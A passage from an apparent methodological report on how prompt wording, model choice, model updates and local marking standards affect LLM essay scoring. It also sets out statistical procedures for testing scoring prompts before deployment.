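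- Stating the share of essays that get each grade lowered the average error by nearly half a mark for Claude and Gemini. It did nothing for GPT's accuracy and pushed GPT's marks, which were already too low, down by another 0.9.
- The warning about bunched marks improved no model and made Claude slightly worse.

The effect of one choice can depend on another. A department that tested only Claude would conclude that the full rubric is harmless, but its scores would become less accurate by more than a mark per essay if it used the same prompt with Gemini.

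### Whether the best prompt differs between universities

The ranking of the 27 prompts at one university was generally a poor guide to their ranking at another. For each model and pair of universities, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The values ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median near zero. For example, Gemini's best prompt had no rubric when results were pooled across universities, but its best prompt at Cambridge included the full rubric.

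Local marking habits could explain this, but so could chance, as the researchers acknowledge. GPT was almost equally accurate with all 27 prompts, so their order would be close to random even if the university made no difference. Only 27 essays came from Cambridge, so one or two unusual ones could reorder the prompts for any model. The trial therefore gives no reason to trust a prompt that another university has validated, but it doesn't prove that each university needs its own. Settling whether it does would take several hundred essays from each university.

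The evidence that accuracy itself varies between universities is much stronger because it comes from 608 held-out assignments. Each model used the prompt with the lowest RMSE in the trial, with changes only to local details such as the university's name and grade distribution. The last row shows the result of giving everyone the average mark.

| | Cambridge, QWK | Cambridge, RMSE | Manchester Met, QWK | Manchester Met, RMSE | Nottingham, QWK | Nottingham, RMSE |
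|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 7.3 | 0.282 | 10.9 | 0.345 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 8.2 | 0.334 | 10.6 | 0.409 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 7.5 | 0.318 | 10.9 | 0.378 | 6.7 |
| Average mark | 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 11.2 | 0 | 7.0 |

GPT had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at Manchester and Nottingham. Anyone who chose a model from the Cambridge results alone would have picked the wrong one for the other two universities, at least on this measure.

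Claude's results at Nottingham show why an RMSE above the baseline can mislead. Its RMSE of 7.6 was worse than the baseline of giving every student the average mark, yet it had the highest QWK of the three models there. Its marks were 3.7 too low on average. Without that bias, its RMSE would have been √(7.6² − 3.7²) = 6.6, better than the baseline.

### Why the same models did worse at Manchester

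One possible reason is the mix of grades. All three models gave marks close to 60 too often, so they should do well wherever most human marks are in the 60s. More than half of the Cambridge marks were in the 60s, compared with 36% of the Manchester marks.

The researchers tested this by calculating the error as if both universities had the same mix of grades. The weighted average of the three models' marks had a mean absolute error of 8.3 at Manchester and 5.2 at Cambridge. The mix of grades accounted for only 0.4 of the 3.1-point gap. The rest came from larger errors at Manchester on work with similar human marks. On assignments that staff had marked in the 60s, for instance, the average error was 5.4 at Manchester and 2.4 at Cambridge.

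The cause of those larger errors is unclear. The Cambridge work was all exam essays, while Manchester's included coursework essays, research reports and case studies, but the type of assignment didn't predict the size of the error within a university. Inconsistent human marking may be part of the cause. Each assignment had a single agreed mark, so nobody can tell how consistently the staff at each university marked. If Manchester's marks were less consistent, even a perfect scorer would show larger errors there.

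The models' main fault did carry over. At every university, their marks were less spread out than the human ones, with standard deviations between 46% and 83% as large. Two assignments that staff had placed 10 marks apart differed by only 2.5 to 3 marks on average when a model marked them. Firsts came out about 12 marks too low and work below 50 about 12 marks too high. (Some of this would happen with any scorer that agrees imperfectly with the human marks, but the narrow spread would not.)

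The three models also erred in the same direction, all scoring too high or all too low, on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. A second company's model is therefore a weak check on the first, and averaging the three models' scores was not reliably more accurate than using the best model alone.

### Other subjects and languages

The UK assignments were all in psychology and in English. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, ran a much wider search on 631 German responses to four economics tasks and four medical ones. In one task, students argued for and against different pay scales for pilots, and in another they advised on a toddler's ear infection. Two to five trained raters had scored each response.

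The researchers tested 523 combinations of model, prompt and task, using 15 open models. For each criterion, they replaced one human rater's scores with a model's and checked whether agreement among the raters fell. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters and missing scores.

For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination maintained or raised agreement, but across all tests of a combination on a criterion, only 14.6% avoided a drop. Agreement was also easier to maintain on some criteria because the human raters barely agreed with each other. In economics, they reached even tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of the 31 criteria.

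In economics, prompts that included a transcript of the raters' training meeting often performed best, while in medicine the best results more often came from asking about one criterion at a time within a running conversation. This difference may be due to rubric length rather than subject, because the medical rubrics had 12 to 20 criteria and the economics rubrics had six or seven.

Some combinations worked well for more than one criterion. Baumartz and colleagues compared the ten best combinations for different criteria and found an average Jaccard index of 0.36 (the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries in both lists), equivalent to about five shared entries in two lists of ten. With around 50 combinations per task, two random lists would share about two. A combination that works for one criterion is therefore a reasonable first candidate for another, but it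 still needs testing. Specialist training gave no apparent advantage to MedGemma, trained on medical text, or Plutus, trained on economic text.

There is little evidence for most other languages. Of the 65 essay-scoring studies that Li and colleagues gathered, 53 used English essays, six used Chinese, two used Japanese, and one each used Arabic, German, Russian and Turkish. Only seven studies scored essays for a content subject such as physics, and only three focused on primary school pupils.

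Li and colleagues also declined to calculate an average level of agreement, partly because some studies reported only their best result and others reported a range, so the synthesis can't show what level is typical. They found higher agreement on standard collections such as ASAP than on smaller sets of classroom work, but they call this a descriptive tendency because the studies differed in many other ways. A school that chooses a prompt because of its published ASAP results may therefore see lower agreement on its own students' work.

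### How large is the gap between types of model?

Hardy combined results statistically for short answers and reports that GPT-style models "underperform encoders by 0.37". Encoders are models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once and don't write replies. The figure isn't an ordinary difference in QWK, where a gap of 0.37 would be enormous.

Before the analysis, Hardy converted each QWK with the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + QWK)/(1 − QWK)), which stretches the scale near 1. The estimated gap was 0.39 on the z scale. Converting 0.39 back as if it were a QWK gives 0.37, but a difference between two z values doesn't convert that way. The size of the gap in QWK depends on the starting point:

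| Encoder's QWK | Its z | GPT-style z (0.39 lower) | GPT-style QWK | Gap in QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 0.85 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Fine-tuned encoders typically reached a QWK of around 0.7 to 0.75 in the studies Hardy used, so the gap is closer to 0.2 than to 0.4. Hardy advises readers to rely only on the direction of such estimates. In one version of the analysis, the gap shrank to 0.14 and was not significant.

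The comparison also can't cleanly separate the effect of model type from the benefit of fine-tuning. Every encoder in the data had been fine-tuned on scored answers, while roughly 490 of about 570 GPT-style results came from prompting alone. Hardy's statistical model includes a term for training method, but it can't fully correct for this without data on prompted encoders.

The data are also narrow and old. All 890 results are for the ten ASAP items and come from eight studies, and the newest GPT-style models tested are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The gap describes prompted models up to early 2025, and a model from late 2026 could perform much better than it suggests.

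Two of Hardy's other findings bear more directly on whether a prompt carries over. Agreement was lower on reading items than on science items, by about 0.1 from a starting QWK of 0.75. For several items, results also varied more with the study and the training method than with the model. Two teams that use the same model may therefore find that it scores different questions poorly, which a single QWK for the whole test would not show.

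### When the provider updates the model

A school that keeps the same prompt, rubric and raters can still get different scores when its model is updated. Sunkavalli found that moving to a newer version within the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, which is 13 marks out of 100 and more than the width of a UK degree class. The update may not be the only cause, because the software that runs the model could have changed at the same time, and all the tests used one hosting platform.

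A prompt can also stop helping when the model is updated. In Yoshida's tests, putting a low-scoring example last made one version of GPT-3.5 more accurate and the next version less accurate. No one could have predicted this from the version names.

Staying with the old version isn't always possible. One provider withdrew Sunkavalli's access to a model in the middle of the study.

### Do better models depend less on the prompt?

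There is some evidence that prompt sensitivity is fading, and if it is, much of this trouble will go away. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions with trivial changes to the template, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Sensitivity was lower in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Adding a few examples to the prompt also reduced it.

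Results from scoring student work support this. GPT-4 was less sensitive than GPT-3.5 to the order of scored examples, and the strict preamble did less damage to the newest closed models than to most open ones. Across 27 quite different prompts, GPT-5.4's RMSE varied by only 0.7 marks.

However, Gemini 3 Flash belongs to the same generation as GPT-5.4, and its RMSE changed by nearly five times as much. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how altered prompts affect results on general benchmarks, found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models when the changes affected individual words or added context, though it was fairly robust to padding. Larger models aren't always more consistent, either. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test of Llama 2 in which the 70-billion-parameter version was more accurate on average than the 7-billion one, but its results varied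 slightly more from prompt to prompt.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, argues that later models depend less on carefully built examples but still react to phrasing, the requested output format and any rubric the prompt implies. Qin and colleagues broke each model's output down into the contributions of particular combinations of words, and found that many of these contributions changed substantially with the template even when the final answer stayed the same. An unchanged score on one response may therefore be less stable than it looks, although it is hard to say what this means for rubric scoring.

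No published comparison of scoring prompts appears to cover the flagship models released in autumn 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 are the strongest models with results on student work, and even they marked the vision exam less accurately under the strict preamble, at least with hidden reasoning switched off.

The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of prompt change. A better model should ignore a change from "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and the trend is in that direction. But a model that follows instructions well should give lower marks when told to withhold partial credit, so this kind of sensitivity could persist or even grow as models improve.

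Local standards are harder still to account for, because even a very capable model can't work out from an essay alone that one department would give it a 58 and another a 65. Corsi and colleagues' prompts supplied some local information through rubrics and grade shares, but included no marked essays. It is unclear whether a few scored examples from each university would have narrowed the differences between universities, but this would be fairly easy to test.

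## How to test prompt sensitivity before deployment

Corsi and colleagues found no prompt that worked best for every model or university, so a school has to test its own prompt on its own students' work. A reasonable test takes a few hundred human-scored responses and a few thousand calls to the model.

Suppose a school wants a model to score a history essay from 0 to 6, and students who score below 3 have to attend a support class.

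### State the use of the scores

Which errors matter depends on how the scores will be used. A researcher who only wants to rank essays can ignore a constant bias, because taking half a point off every score leaves the order unchanged. In the history example, the same half point could send many students to a class they don't need.

Before testing, the school should write down how it will use the scores, its main measure of accuracy and the largest change between prompt variants that it will accept. It might decide that no rewording may move the average score by more than 0.2 points or change more than 5% of the support-class decisions. If the school sets these limits after seeing the results, it can easily choose limits that its preferred prompt already meets.

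### Collect double-scored responses and split them

At least two people should score each response independently, and the school should keep both scores and the names of the raters. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, could not calculate how well the human raters agreed with each other because nobody had recorded which expert gave which scores to the 67 Italian psychology essays. The five models they tested agreed poorly with the human scores, and we can't tell how much of that disagreement came from inconsistent human marking.

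The sample needs responses at every score level. A random sample of 100 history essays might include only three 0s and two 6s, too few to show whether the model recognises either score. The school can add essays at the rare levels, then weight each essay by its level's share of all essays divided by that level's share of the sample. If 5% of all essays earn a 0 but 15% of the sample does, each of those essays gets a weight of one third.

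Several raters should score the student work, in mixed pairs. On the vision exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied, ten fixed pairs of graders each marked a different batch of students. The average gap between the two graders' totals was 0.85 points in one pair and 3.55 in another. In one pair, one grader gave the same papers 3.11 points more on average than the other. If a school takes all its human scores from one such pair, it is partly testing whether the model's scores match that pair's grading habits.

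The human scores are also worth checking for errors. Nine students on the machine learning exam had a 0 from one grader and a nonzero mark from the other. In one test set of 208 students, a single such record made the models' scores look more than 0.2 points further from one grader's scores than from the other's.

The school then splits the responses into a selection set, which it uses to choose the prompt, and a held-out set, which it does not use until the choice is final. With 300 history essays, it might use 100 for selection and hold out 200. Both sets should have a similar mix of scores, and each student's work should stay in one set. Scored examples for the prompt come from a separate pool.

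### List four kinds of variant

| Kind of variant | Examples for the history essay | What a large change in scores would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings that keep the meaning | Different synonyms, headings or output format | The scores depend on accidents of wording |
| Edits a teacher might make | "Be strict about unsupported claims", "Ignore spelling" | Nobody should edit the prompt without a new test |
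| Changes in context | No model answer, a shorter rubric, the source text in another place | The school has to keep this material the same for everyone |
| Redrawn or reordered examples | Another random draw of four essays, or the same four reversed | The scores depend on which essays someone happened to pick |

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, suggests fixing the rubric first and then testing six to ten wordings that differ only in things that shouldn't affect the score, such as the order of the descriptions, the role and the output format. Two experts should confirm that the versions are equivalent before the model scores anything. Including a version that adds a criterion makes the prompt look more sensitive than it is, because that version is a different test. Using near-identical versions makes the prompt look less sensitive than it is.

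A change of role belongs in this group only if it adds no scoring rule. The strict preamble on the programming exams added two scoring rules.

The school could ask three teachers to improve the prompt, then check how far each well-meant edit moves the scores. These edits often change the prompt's meaning, so lower scores after a teacher adds "be strict" don't necessarily indicate a fault.

The earlier design, which uses short and long versions of both relevant and irrelevant material, separates the effect of context length from the effect of its content.

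### Measure run-to-run noise

Some models score the same student response differently when they receive an identical prompt twice. The school needs to know how large this variation is before it can interpret a difference between two prompt variants, so it should first send the same prompt five times for each of about 50 responses.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical scores. Habibullah and colleagues ran Gemini Flash-Lite five times at temperature zero on both exams. It gave every answer on the vision exam the same score all five times, but did so for only 59.3% of answers on the machine learning exam. Checking repeatability on the vision exam alone would have missed this variation.

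At a temperature of 0.5, the five scores for an answer had a median standard deviation of 0.65 points on the vision exam and 0.98 on the machine learning exam. Averaging the five scores did not make up for the extra noise. On the vision exam, the averaged scores had a mean absolute error of 3.51 at a temperature of 0.5 and 3.38 at zero.

Whether a model's scores seem repeatable can depend on the measure used. Gaggioli and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, score each essay three times at a temperature of 0.25. They measured consistency with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the repeats rank the essays identically and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The median W was below 0.30, which is poor, although they describe the models as highly consistent in the paper's introduction.

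The narrow range of scores may explain the contradiction. Claude's average totals all lay between 28 and 30 out of 30, so a one-point change could move an essay from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top. It therefore helps to report the share of identical scores and the typical size of a change as well as a measure based on ranks.

### Cross the changes or make them one at a time

The plan that needs the fewest prompts compares one starting prompt with versions that each make a single change to it. With four possible changes, this takes five prompts, but it can't show whether the effect of one change depends on another. A crossed design includes every combination of changes, which takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 prompts.

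Habibullah and colleagues tested the two credit rules in a small crossed design. For Mistral-Small-24B, the minimum-score rule raised the MAE by 4.7 points on its own. It added nothing when the prompt also banned partial credit, because the model was already giving everyone zero. Someone who tested the rule only alongside the ban would have concluded that it was harmless.

Crossing the factors also makes better use of each call. In a design with 16 prompts, eight include the model answer and eight don't, so the comparison uses eight prompts per side instead of one. Detecting combined effects still takes a lot of data, and even the 27 prompts per model that Corsi and colleagues used were too few to rule such effects out.

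Testing every combination of the ideas on the list would be too expensive, so the school could test combinations of the choices most likely to affect one another and test the rest separately. For the history essay, two wordings, a prompt with or without the model answer, and four draws of examples make 16 prompts. Scoring 100 essays with each prompt takes 1,600 calls, or 3,200 if each essay is scored twice per prompt.

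### Score the same responses and report the whole spread

Every variant has to score the same responses, because some responses are easier to score than others. On the first 100 vision students, gemini-3-flash-preview had an MAE of 1.25 without the breakdown of points and 1.23 with the full prompt. Comparing the 1.25 with the full prompt's MAE of 1.64 on all 570 students would make removing the breakdown look like a clear improvement.

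The report on the test should list every variant, including the worst. Here are invented results for 100 history essays, 30 of which the human raters scored below 3:

| Variant | MAE | Bias | Essays below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.52 | −0.05 | 31 |
| Reworded rubric | 0.54 | −0.10 | 33 |
| "Be strict about unsupported claims" | 0.60 | −0.35 | 44 |
| No model answer | 0.53 | +0.15 | 26 |
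| New draw of examples | 0.55 | +0.02 | 29 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) varies by only 0.08 points, but the support class has 26 students under one prompt variant and 44 under another, so the decision depends on the prompt for at least 18 students. The school should also count the unusable replies for each variant.

A spread in total scores can hide larger problems on single questions. On the vision exam, Flash-Lite's total was 1.78 points too low on average. It marked question 2 too low by 2.12 points and question 3 too high by 0.63, and these errors partly cancelled. Its ranking of students also agreed less with the human graders' ranking on question 2 (rank correlation 0.65) than on the total (0.84).

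### Test whether the difference between two variants is real

A paired bootstrap estimates how much a difference between two variants might change with another group of students. For the history essay, it works like this:

1. For each student, calculate the size of variant A's error minus the size of variant B's error.
2. Draw 100 students at random from the 100 in the sample, putting each one back after drawing, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
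3. Average the differences for the students drawn.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the averages. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of students alone.

Pairing the errors by essay usually narrows the interval for the difference between two prompts, because an essay that is hard to score under one prompt is usually hard under the other. Suppose variant A has an MAE of 0.60 and B has 0.52, each variant's absolute errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two sets have a correlation of 0.8. If the school treated the two sets as unrelated, the interval for the difference of 0.08 would run from about −0.06 to 0.22. The paired interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.14, which excludes zero.

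The program should sample whole students rather than single scores. If each student wrote two essays or received six criterion scores, all of a student's scores should enter the sample together because they are not independent. McNemar's test is unreliable for the same reason when several decisions concern one answer.

Testing many variants makes a false alarm more likely. Huynh and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and used the 25th and 975th sorted values as the ends of the interval for a single comparison. When they compared three conditions, they widened the interval to roughly the 8th and 992nd values using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. A school that compares ten variants with its original prompt would take the 25th value from each end of 10,000 samples.

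These intervals describe uncertainty about students only. They don't cover other raters, a later version of the model or wordings that nobody tried.

### Why the best of 27 prompts looks better than it is

Suppose a school tries 27 equally good prompts, each with a true MAE of 0.60. With 100 essays and the standard deviation of 0.5 from above, chance typically moves each measured MAE by about 0.05. If the 27 results were independent, the lowest would be about twice that far below the true MAE, so the best prompt would appear to have an MAE of about 0.50 and the worst about 0.70.

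The real effect is smaller because all 27 prompts score the same essays, so their chance errors are correlated. If that correlation is 0.8, the best prompt would appear to have an MAE of about 0.56 and the worst about 0.64, a gap of about 0.08 even though the prompts are equally accurate.

The gap between Corsi and colleagues' best and worst prompts is inflated in the same way.

To get an unbiased estimate of accuracy, the school picks a prompt using the selection set, runs it once on the held-out responses and reports that result, even if it is worse than the result on the selection set. The school can also test the edits teachers are likely to make on the held-out set, provided it doesn't use the results to pick a different prompt. If someone does change the prompt after seeing the held-out results, those responses have become part of the selection set, and the school needs new ones for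 an unbiased estimate.

When several prompts are about equally accurate on the selection set, the shortest or cheapest is a better choice than one that is more accurate by only a few thousandths.

### Generalizability theory

A table of variants shows how much the average score moves, but not how much one student's score depends on the prompt. Generalizability theory can be used to estimate this by dividing the variance in scores among its sources. Test developers have long used it to study human raters, and *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to human and language-model raters on writing tasks from the AP Chinese exam.

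For a test with one model, in which every wording scores every response once, there are three sources:

- **Responses.** Some responses get higher scores than others whichever wording the model receives. This is the variance the school wants.
- **Prompts.** Some wordings produce higher scores across the board.
- **The remainder.** Some wordings favour particular responses, and repeated runs differ.

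Dependability is the share of the variance that comes from the responses. If the school averages each student's score over k wordings, the unwanted variance shrinks:

dependability = V(responses) / (V(responses) + (V(prompts) + V(remainder)) / k)

Suppose the variances for the history essay are 0.80 for responses, 0.04 for prompts and 0.16 for the remainder. With one prompt, dependability is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 0.80. Averaging scores over four prompts divides the 0.20 by four, which raises dependability to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 0.94. The typical error from the choice of prompt and run falls from √0.20 = 0.45 points to √0.05 = 0.22 points.

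If only the ranking matters, the school can leave out the prompt variance, because a wording that lowers every score equally doesn't change the order. Dependability with one prompt is then 0.80 / 0.96 = 0.83.

The variances can be calculated with a two-way analysis of variance, which most statistics programs and spreadsheets can run. The analysis gives a mean square for each source of variance. With 100 essays and eight wordings, the example would have mean squares of 6.56 for responses, 4.16 for prompts and 0.16 for the remainder. The response variance is (6.56 − 0.16) / 8 = 0.80, and the prompt variance is (4.16 − 0.16) / 100 = 0.04.

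Repeating the same prompt helps less than varying it. Suppose 0.10 of the 0.16 comes from wordings that favour particular responses and 0.06 from run-to-run noise. Four runs of one prompt reduce the noise to 0.015 but don't change the other terms, so dependability rises only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.015) = 0.84. Four different wordings use the same number of calls and raise dependability to 0.94.

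Kishore illustrates this with simulated data on 120 short requests written by English learners, in which three models score each request with four prompt wordings and five runs. Agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt and model was high (0.91 to 0.94), but dependability was much lower once the choice of wording and model counted as a source of error.

| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per response | For ranking | For actual scores |
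|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Kishore chose the variances, so the table shows how the method works but isn't evidence about any real model. In these data, scores varied more between models than between wordings, so adding a second model helped most.

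A school that has settled on one model can leave that model's disagreements with other models out of the calculation. By the same formulas, dependability for actual scores would then be 0.81 with one prompt wording and 0.94 with four, but these figures cover only how that one model scores.

The figures can be misleading if the test uses too few wordings or too many essays from the top and bottom of the scale. Kishore estimated the prompt variance at 0.053, but with only four wordings the 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Extra essays at the extremes increase the response variance, which makes any scorer look more dependable. If the response variance in the history example were 0.40 instead of 0.80, dependability with one prompt would fall from 0.80 to 0.67, although the prompt would be just as unstable.

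### Consistent scores can all be wrong in the same direction

If every wording made the model score every history essay one point too low, none of the three variances would change, and dependability over four prompts would still be 0.94. Averaging over wordings can't reveal an error they all share, so the school also has to compare the model's scores with human ones.

Even that comparison can miss a bias that affects only some students. Kishore simulated data in which the models, but not the human raters, gave higher scores to longer responses. The average of the 12 model scores had a QWK of 0.72 with the human raters and almost no overall bias, which would satisfy the usual benchmarks. But for every 9.5 extra words (one standard deviation of length), the model's score rose by 0.23 points relative to the human score. The length bias also raised dependability, because it counted as a real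 difference between responses.

The school can look for such a bias by plotting the model score minus the human score against length, spelling errors or anything else that might sway the model. A sloping regression line suggests a problem. Kishore cautions that if the model's scores are more spread out than the human ones, the difference will be larger for strong students, so it will seem related to anything strong students do more often. Including the human score in the regression guards against this.

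### How many responses it takes to detect a bias

Kucia and colleagues used the bootstrap to find the smallest sample that reveals a scoring bias. They started with five essays, drew 10,000 bootstrap samples and calculated a 95% interval for the bias. If the interval included zero, they added five essays and repeated the process. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B, with ranges where the results differed between the two parts of a dataset.

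| Score and prompt | Bias | Essays needed |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE grammar, criterion names only | −1.04 | 5 |
| ASAP 2.0 overall score, short prompt | −0.39 | 20 |
| ELLIPSE cohesion, criterion names only | −0.12 | 70–85 |
| ASAP 2.0 overall score, full descriptions | −0.05 | 515–1,460 |

A simple formula gives similar answers:

n = (1.96 × SD / bias)²

SD is the standard deviation of the differences between model and human scores. If it is 0.8 points, detecting a bias of 0.2 takes about 62 responses, and detecting a bias of 0.66 takes about 6. The formula also fits Kucia and colleagues' second row. Their figures imply an SD of about 0.80, so the formula gives 17 essays to detect a bias of 0.39. Their method increased the number of essays in steps of five.

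Both methods give the minimum number of responses. With 62 responses and a true bias of 0.2, the estimate will fall below 0.2 about half the time, and the interval will then usually include zero. An 80% chance of detecting the bias requires about twice as many responses, 126 for a bias of 0.2 and 12 for 0.66. Stopping at the first interval that excludes zero also favors samples that exclude it by chance, and a bootstrap from five essays can only resample the same five numbers. Kucia and colleagues' figures of five are best read as "very few" rather than as a recommended sample size.

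Correcting a bias takes more data than detecting it. With 62 responses, the estimate has a margin of about 0.2 points either way, so when the measured bias is −0.2, the true bias could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 takes about 246 responses. The same sample sizes apply to each group the school checks separately, so checking for a bias of 0.2 at each of the history essay's seven score levels would take at least 62 essays per level, or 434 in all.

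### Compare the model with another human rater

A human rater's scores contain errors too, so a fair question is whether the model disagrees with the raters more than another rater would. Comparing a model with the average of two raters makes it look slightly too good. Habibullah and colleagues avoid this with a paired third-grader test, which treats the model as a third grader and compares it with each human separately. For each student, they calculate

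d = (|model − A| + |model − B|) / 2 − |A − B|

where A and B are the two graders' marks. If the graders give 26 and 30 and the model gives 29, the model is 3 points from one and 1 point from the other, an average of 2. The graders are 4 points apart, so d = 2 − 4 = −2. If the model gives 33 instead, d is 5 − 4 = +1. An average d below zero means that the model disagrees with the graders less than they disagree with each other.

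The table shows results for 570 students on the vision exam, all with the neutral prompt.

| Model | MAE against the graders' average | Average d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 1.64 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.36) |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 1.86 | −0.37 (−0.55 to −0.18) |
| Flash-Lite, hidden reasoning on | 2.05 | −0.19 (−0.39 to +0.01) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | +0.19 (−0.02 to +0.41) |
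| Flash-Lite, hidden reasoning off | 3.34 | +1.03 (+0.77 to +1.29) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | +1.13 (+0.88 to +1.37) |

The paired test doesn't show that GPT-5.5 did better than a human grader, even though its MAE was below the 2.61 points that separated the two graders. The test's interval includes zero, so the model could be about as good as another grader or up to 0.41 points worse. Flash-Lite went from clearly worse than a grader to about level with one when the researchers switched on hidden reasoning, so a result applies to the set-up tested and not to the model in general.

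Five small open models were fine-tuned on human marks from both exams and tested on held-out students. In nine of the ten results, the model's marks were significantly closer to the graders' marks than the graders' marks were to each other, though some of the vision exam results met this standard only narrowly. After fine-tuning, the three harsh preambles raised MAE by at most 0.32 points. Before fine-tuning, the strict preamble had raised it by nearly 20 points for one of these models.

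A school with three or more raters can use the test proposed in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether that rater's scores or the model's are closer to the other raters' scores. Suppose three teachers give an essay 3, 4 and 4, and the model gives it 4. The model does better than the teacher who gave a 3, because its score is closer to the other two teachers' scores. It ties with each of the other teachers, and a tie counts for both the model and the teacher.

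For each teacher, this gives the percentage of essays on which the model did at least as well as the teacher and the percentage on which the teacher did at least as well as the model. The model wins against a teacher if its percentage is significantly higher than the teacher's percentage minus a margin. It passes if it wins against at least half of the teachers, after correcting for multiple tests.

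Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more money. With a margin of 0.2, a model that does at least as well on 70% of essays can win against a teacher who does so on 80%. That may be sensible for labelling research data, but a school that scores students' exams has less reason to accept a worse scorer to save money, and could set the margin at or near zero.

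In experiments with models such as GPT-4o, fewer than 100 items were usually enough for a good model to pass with a margin of 0.2, and 100 to 150 were usually enough with a margin of 0.1. A margin of zero would require more items.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to cases where different people score different responses, which is common in schools. The program takes three human scores for each response, replaces one with the model's score and checks how much agreement within the group falls. It repeats this on many random samples of responses. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, allowing for chance. If the human raters' agreement is 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.30, so agreement with the model in the group must stay above 0.67.

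In simulations with 100 items, this test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the more accurate models. On real tasks such as labelling hate speech and rating summaries, 18 models passed in 35% of cases with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They passed in 47% of cases when each model used the best of up to five kinds of prompt. Some of that rise may come from the same selection effect that makes the best of 27 prompts look better than it is.

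Passing the test means little if the human raters barely agree. Omar and colleagues found that a model giving random answers never passed when human agreement was above 0.1 but sometimes passed below it, because the test permits a larger loss when humans disagree more. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. That is still very low for scores that affect students, so a school with agreement near that level should improve its rubric or train its raters before testing a model.

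## Deciding whether to use the scores and when to test again

Large testing programmes usually judge an automated scorer against a few numerical limits that come from ETS, the organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL. Williamson, Xi and Breyer published the approach in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), also at ETS, restate the limits in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*:

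- QWK, or the correlation, between model and human scores is at least 0.70.
- QWK is less than 0.10 below human-human agreement.
- The average model score is less than 0.15 standard deviations from the average human score.

For separate groups of students, such as English learners, the usual limit on the average difference is tighter, at 0.10 standard deviations.

To check the third limit, a school divides the scoring bias by the standard deviation of the human scores. If human scores for a history essay have a standard deviation of 1 point, a bias of −0.2 points is too large.

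The 0.70 threshold is a convention, not a figure based on the needs of any particular exam. A correlation of 0.70 means the model's scores account for about half of the variance in the human scores (0.7² = 0.49).

Passing these limits doesn't show that a model can replace human raters. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for automated scores used alongside human scoring in high-stakes tests. Their framework also covers whether the scorer suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether the scores generalize across tasks, and how their use affects students.

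### What a fixed QWK limit misses

A minimum QWK of 0.70 can be too strict for one exam and too loose for another, because the QWK a good scorer can reach depends on how consistent the human raters are. Uto simulated two raters who scored responses from 0 to 10 with small or large random errors.

| QWK | Errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 | Errors with a standard deviation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
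| Between the two raters | 0.965 | 0.482 |
| Scorer as error-prone as one rater | 0.974 | 0.563 |
| Perfect scorer | 0.982 | 0.797 |

A scorer as good as either of the inconsistent raters would fail the 0.70 limit. A scorer compared with the consistent raters could pass at 0.75 and still make far larger errors than a human.

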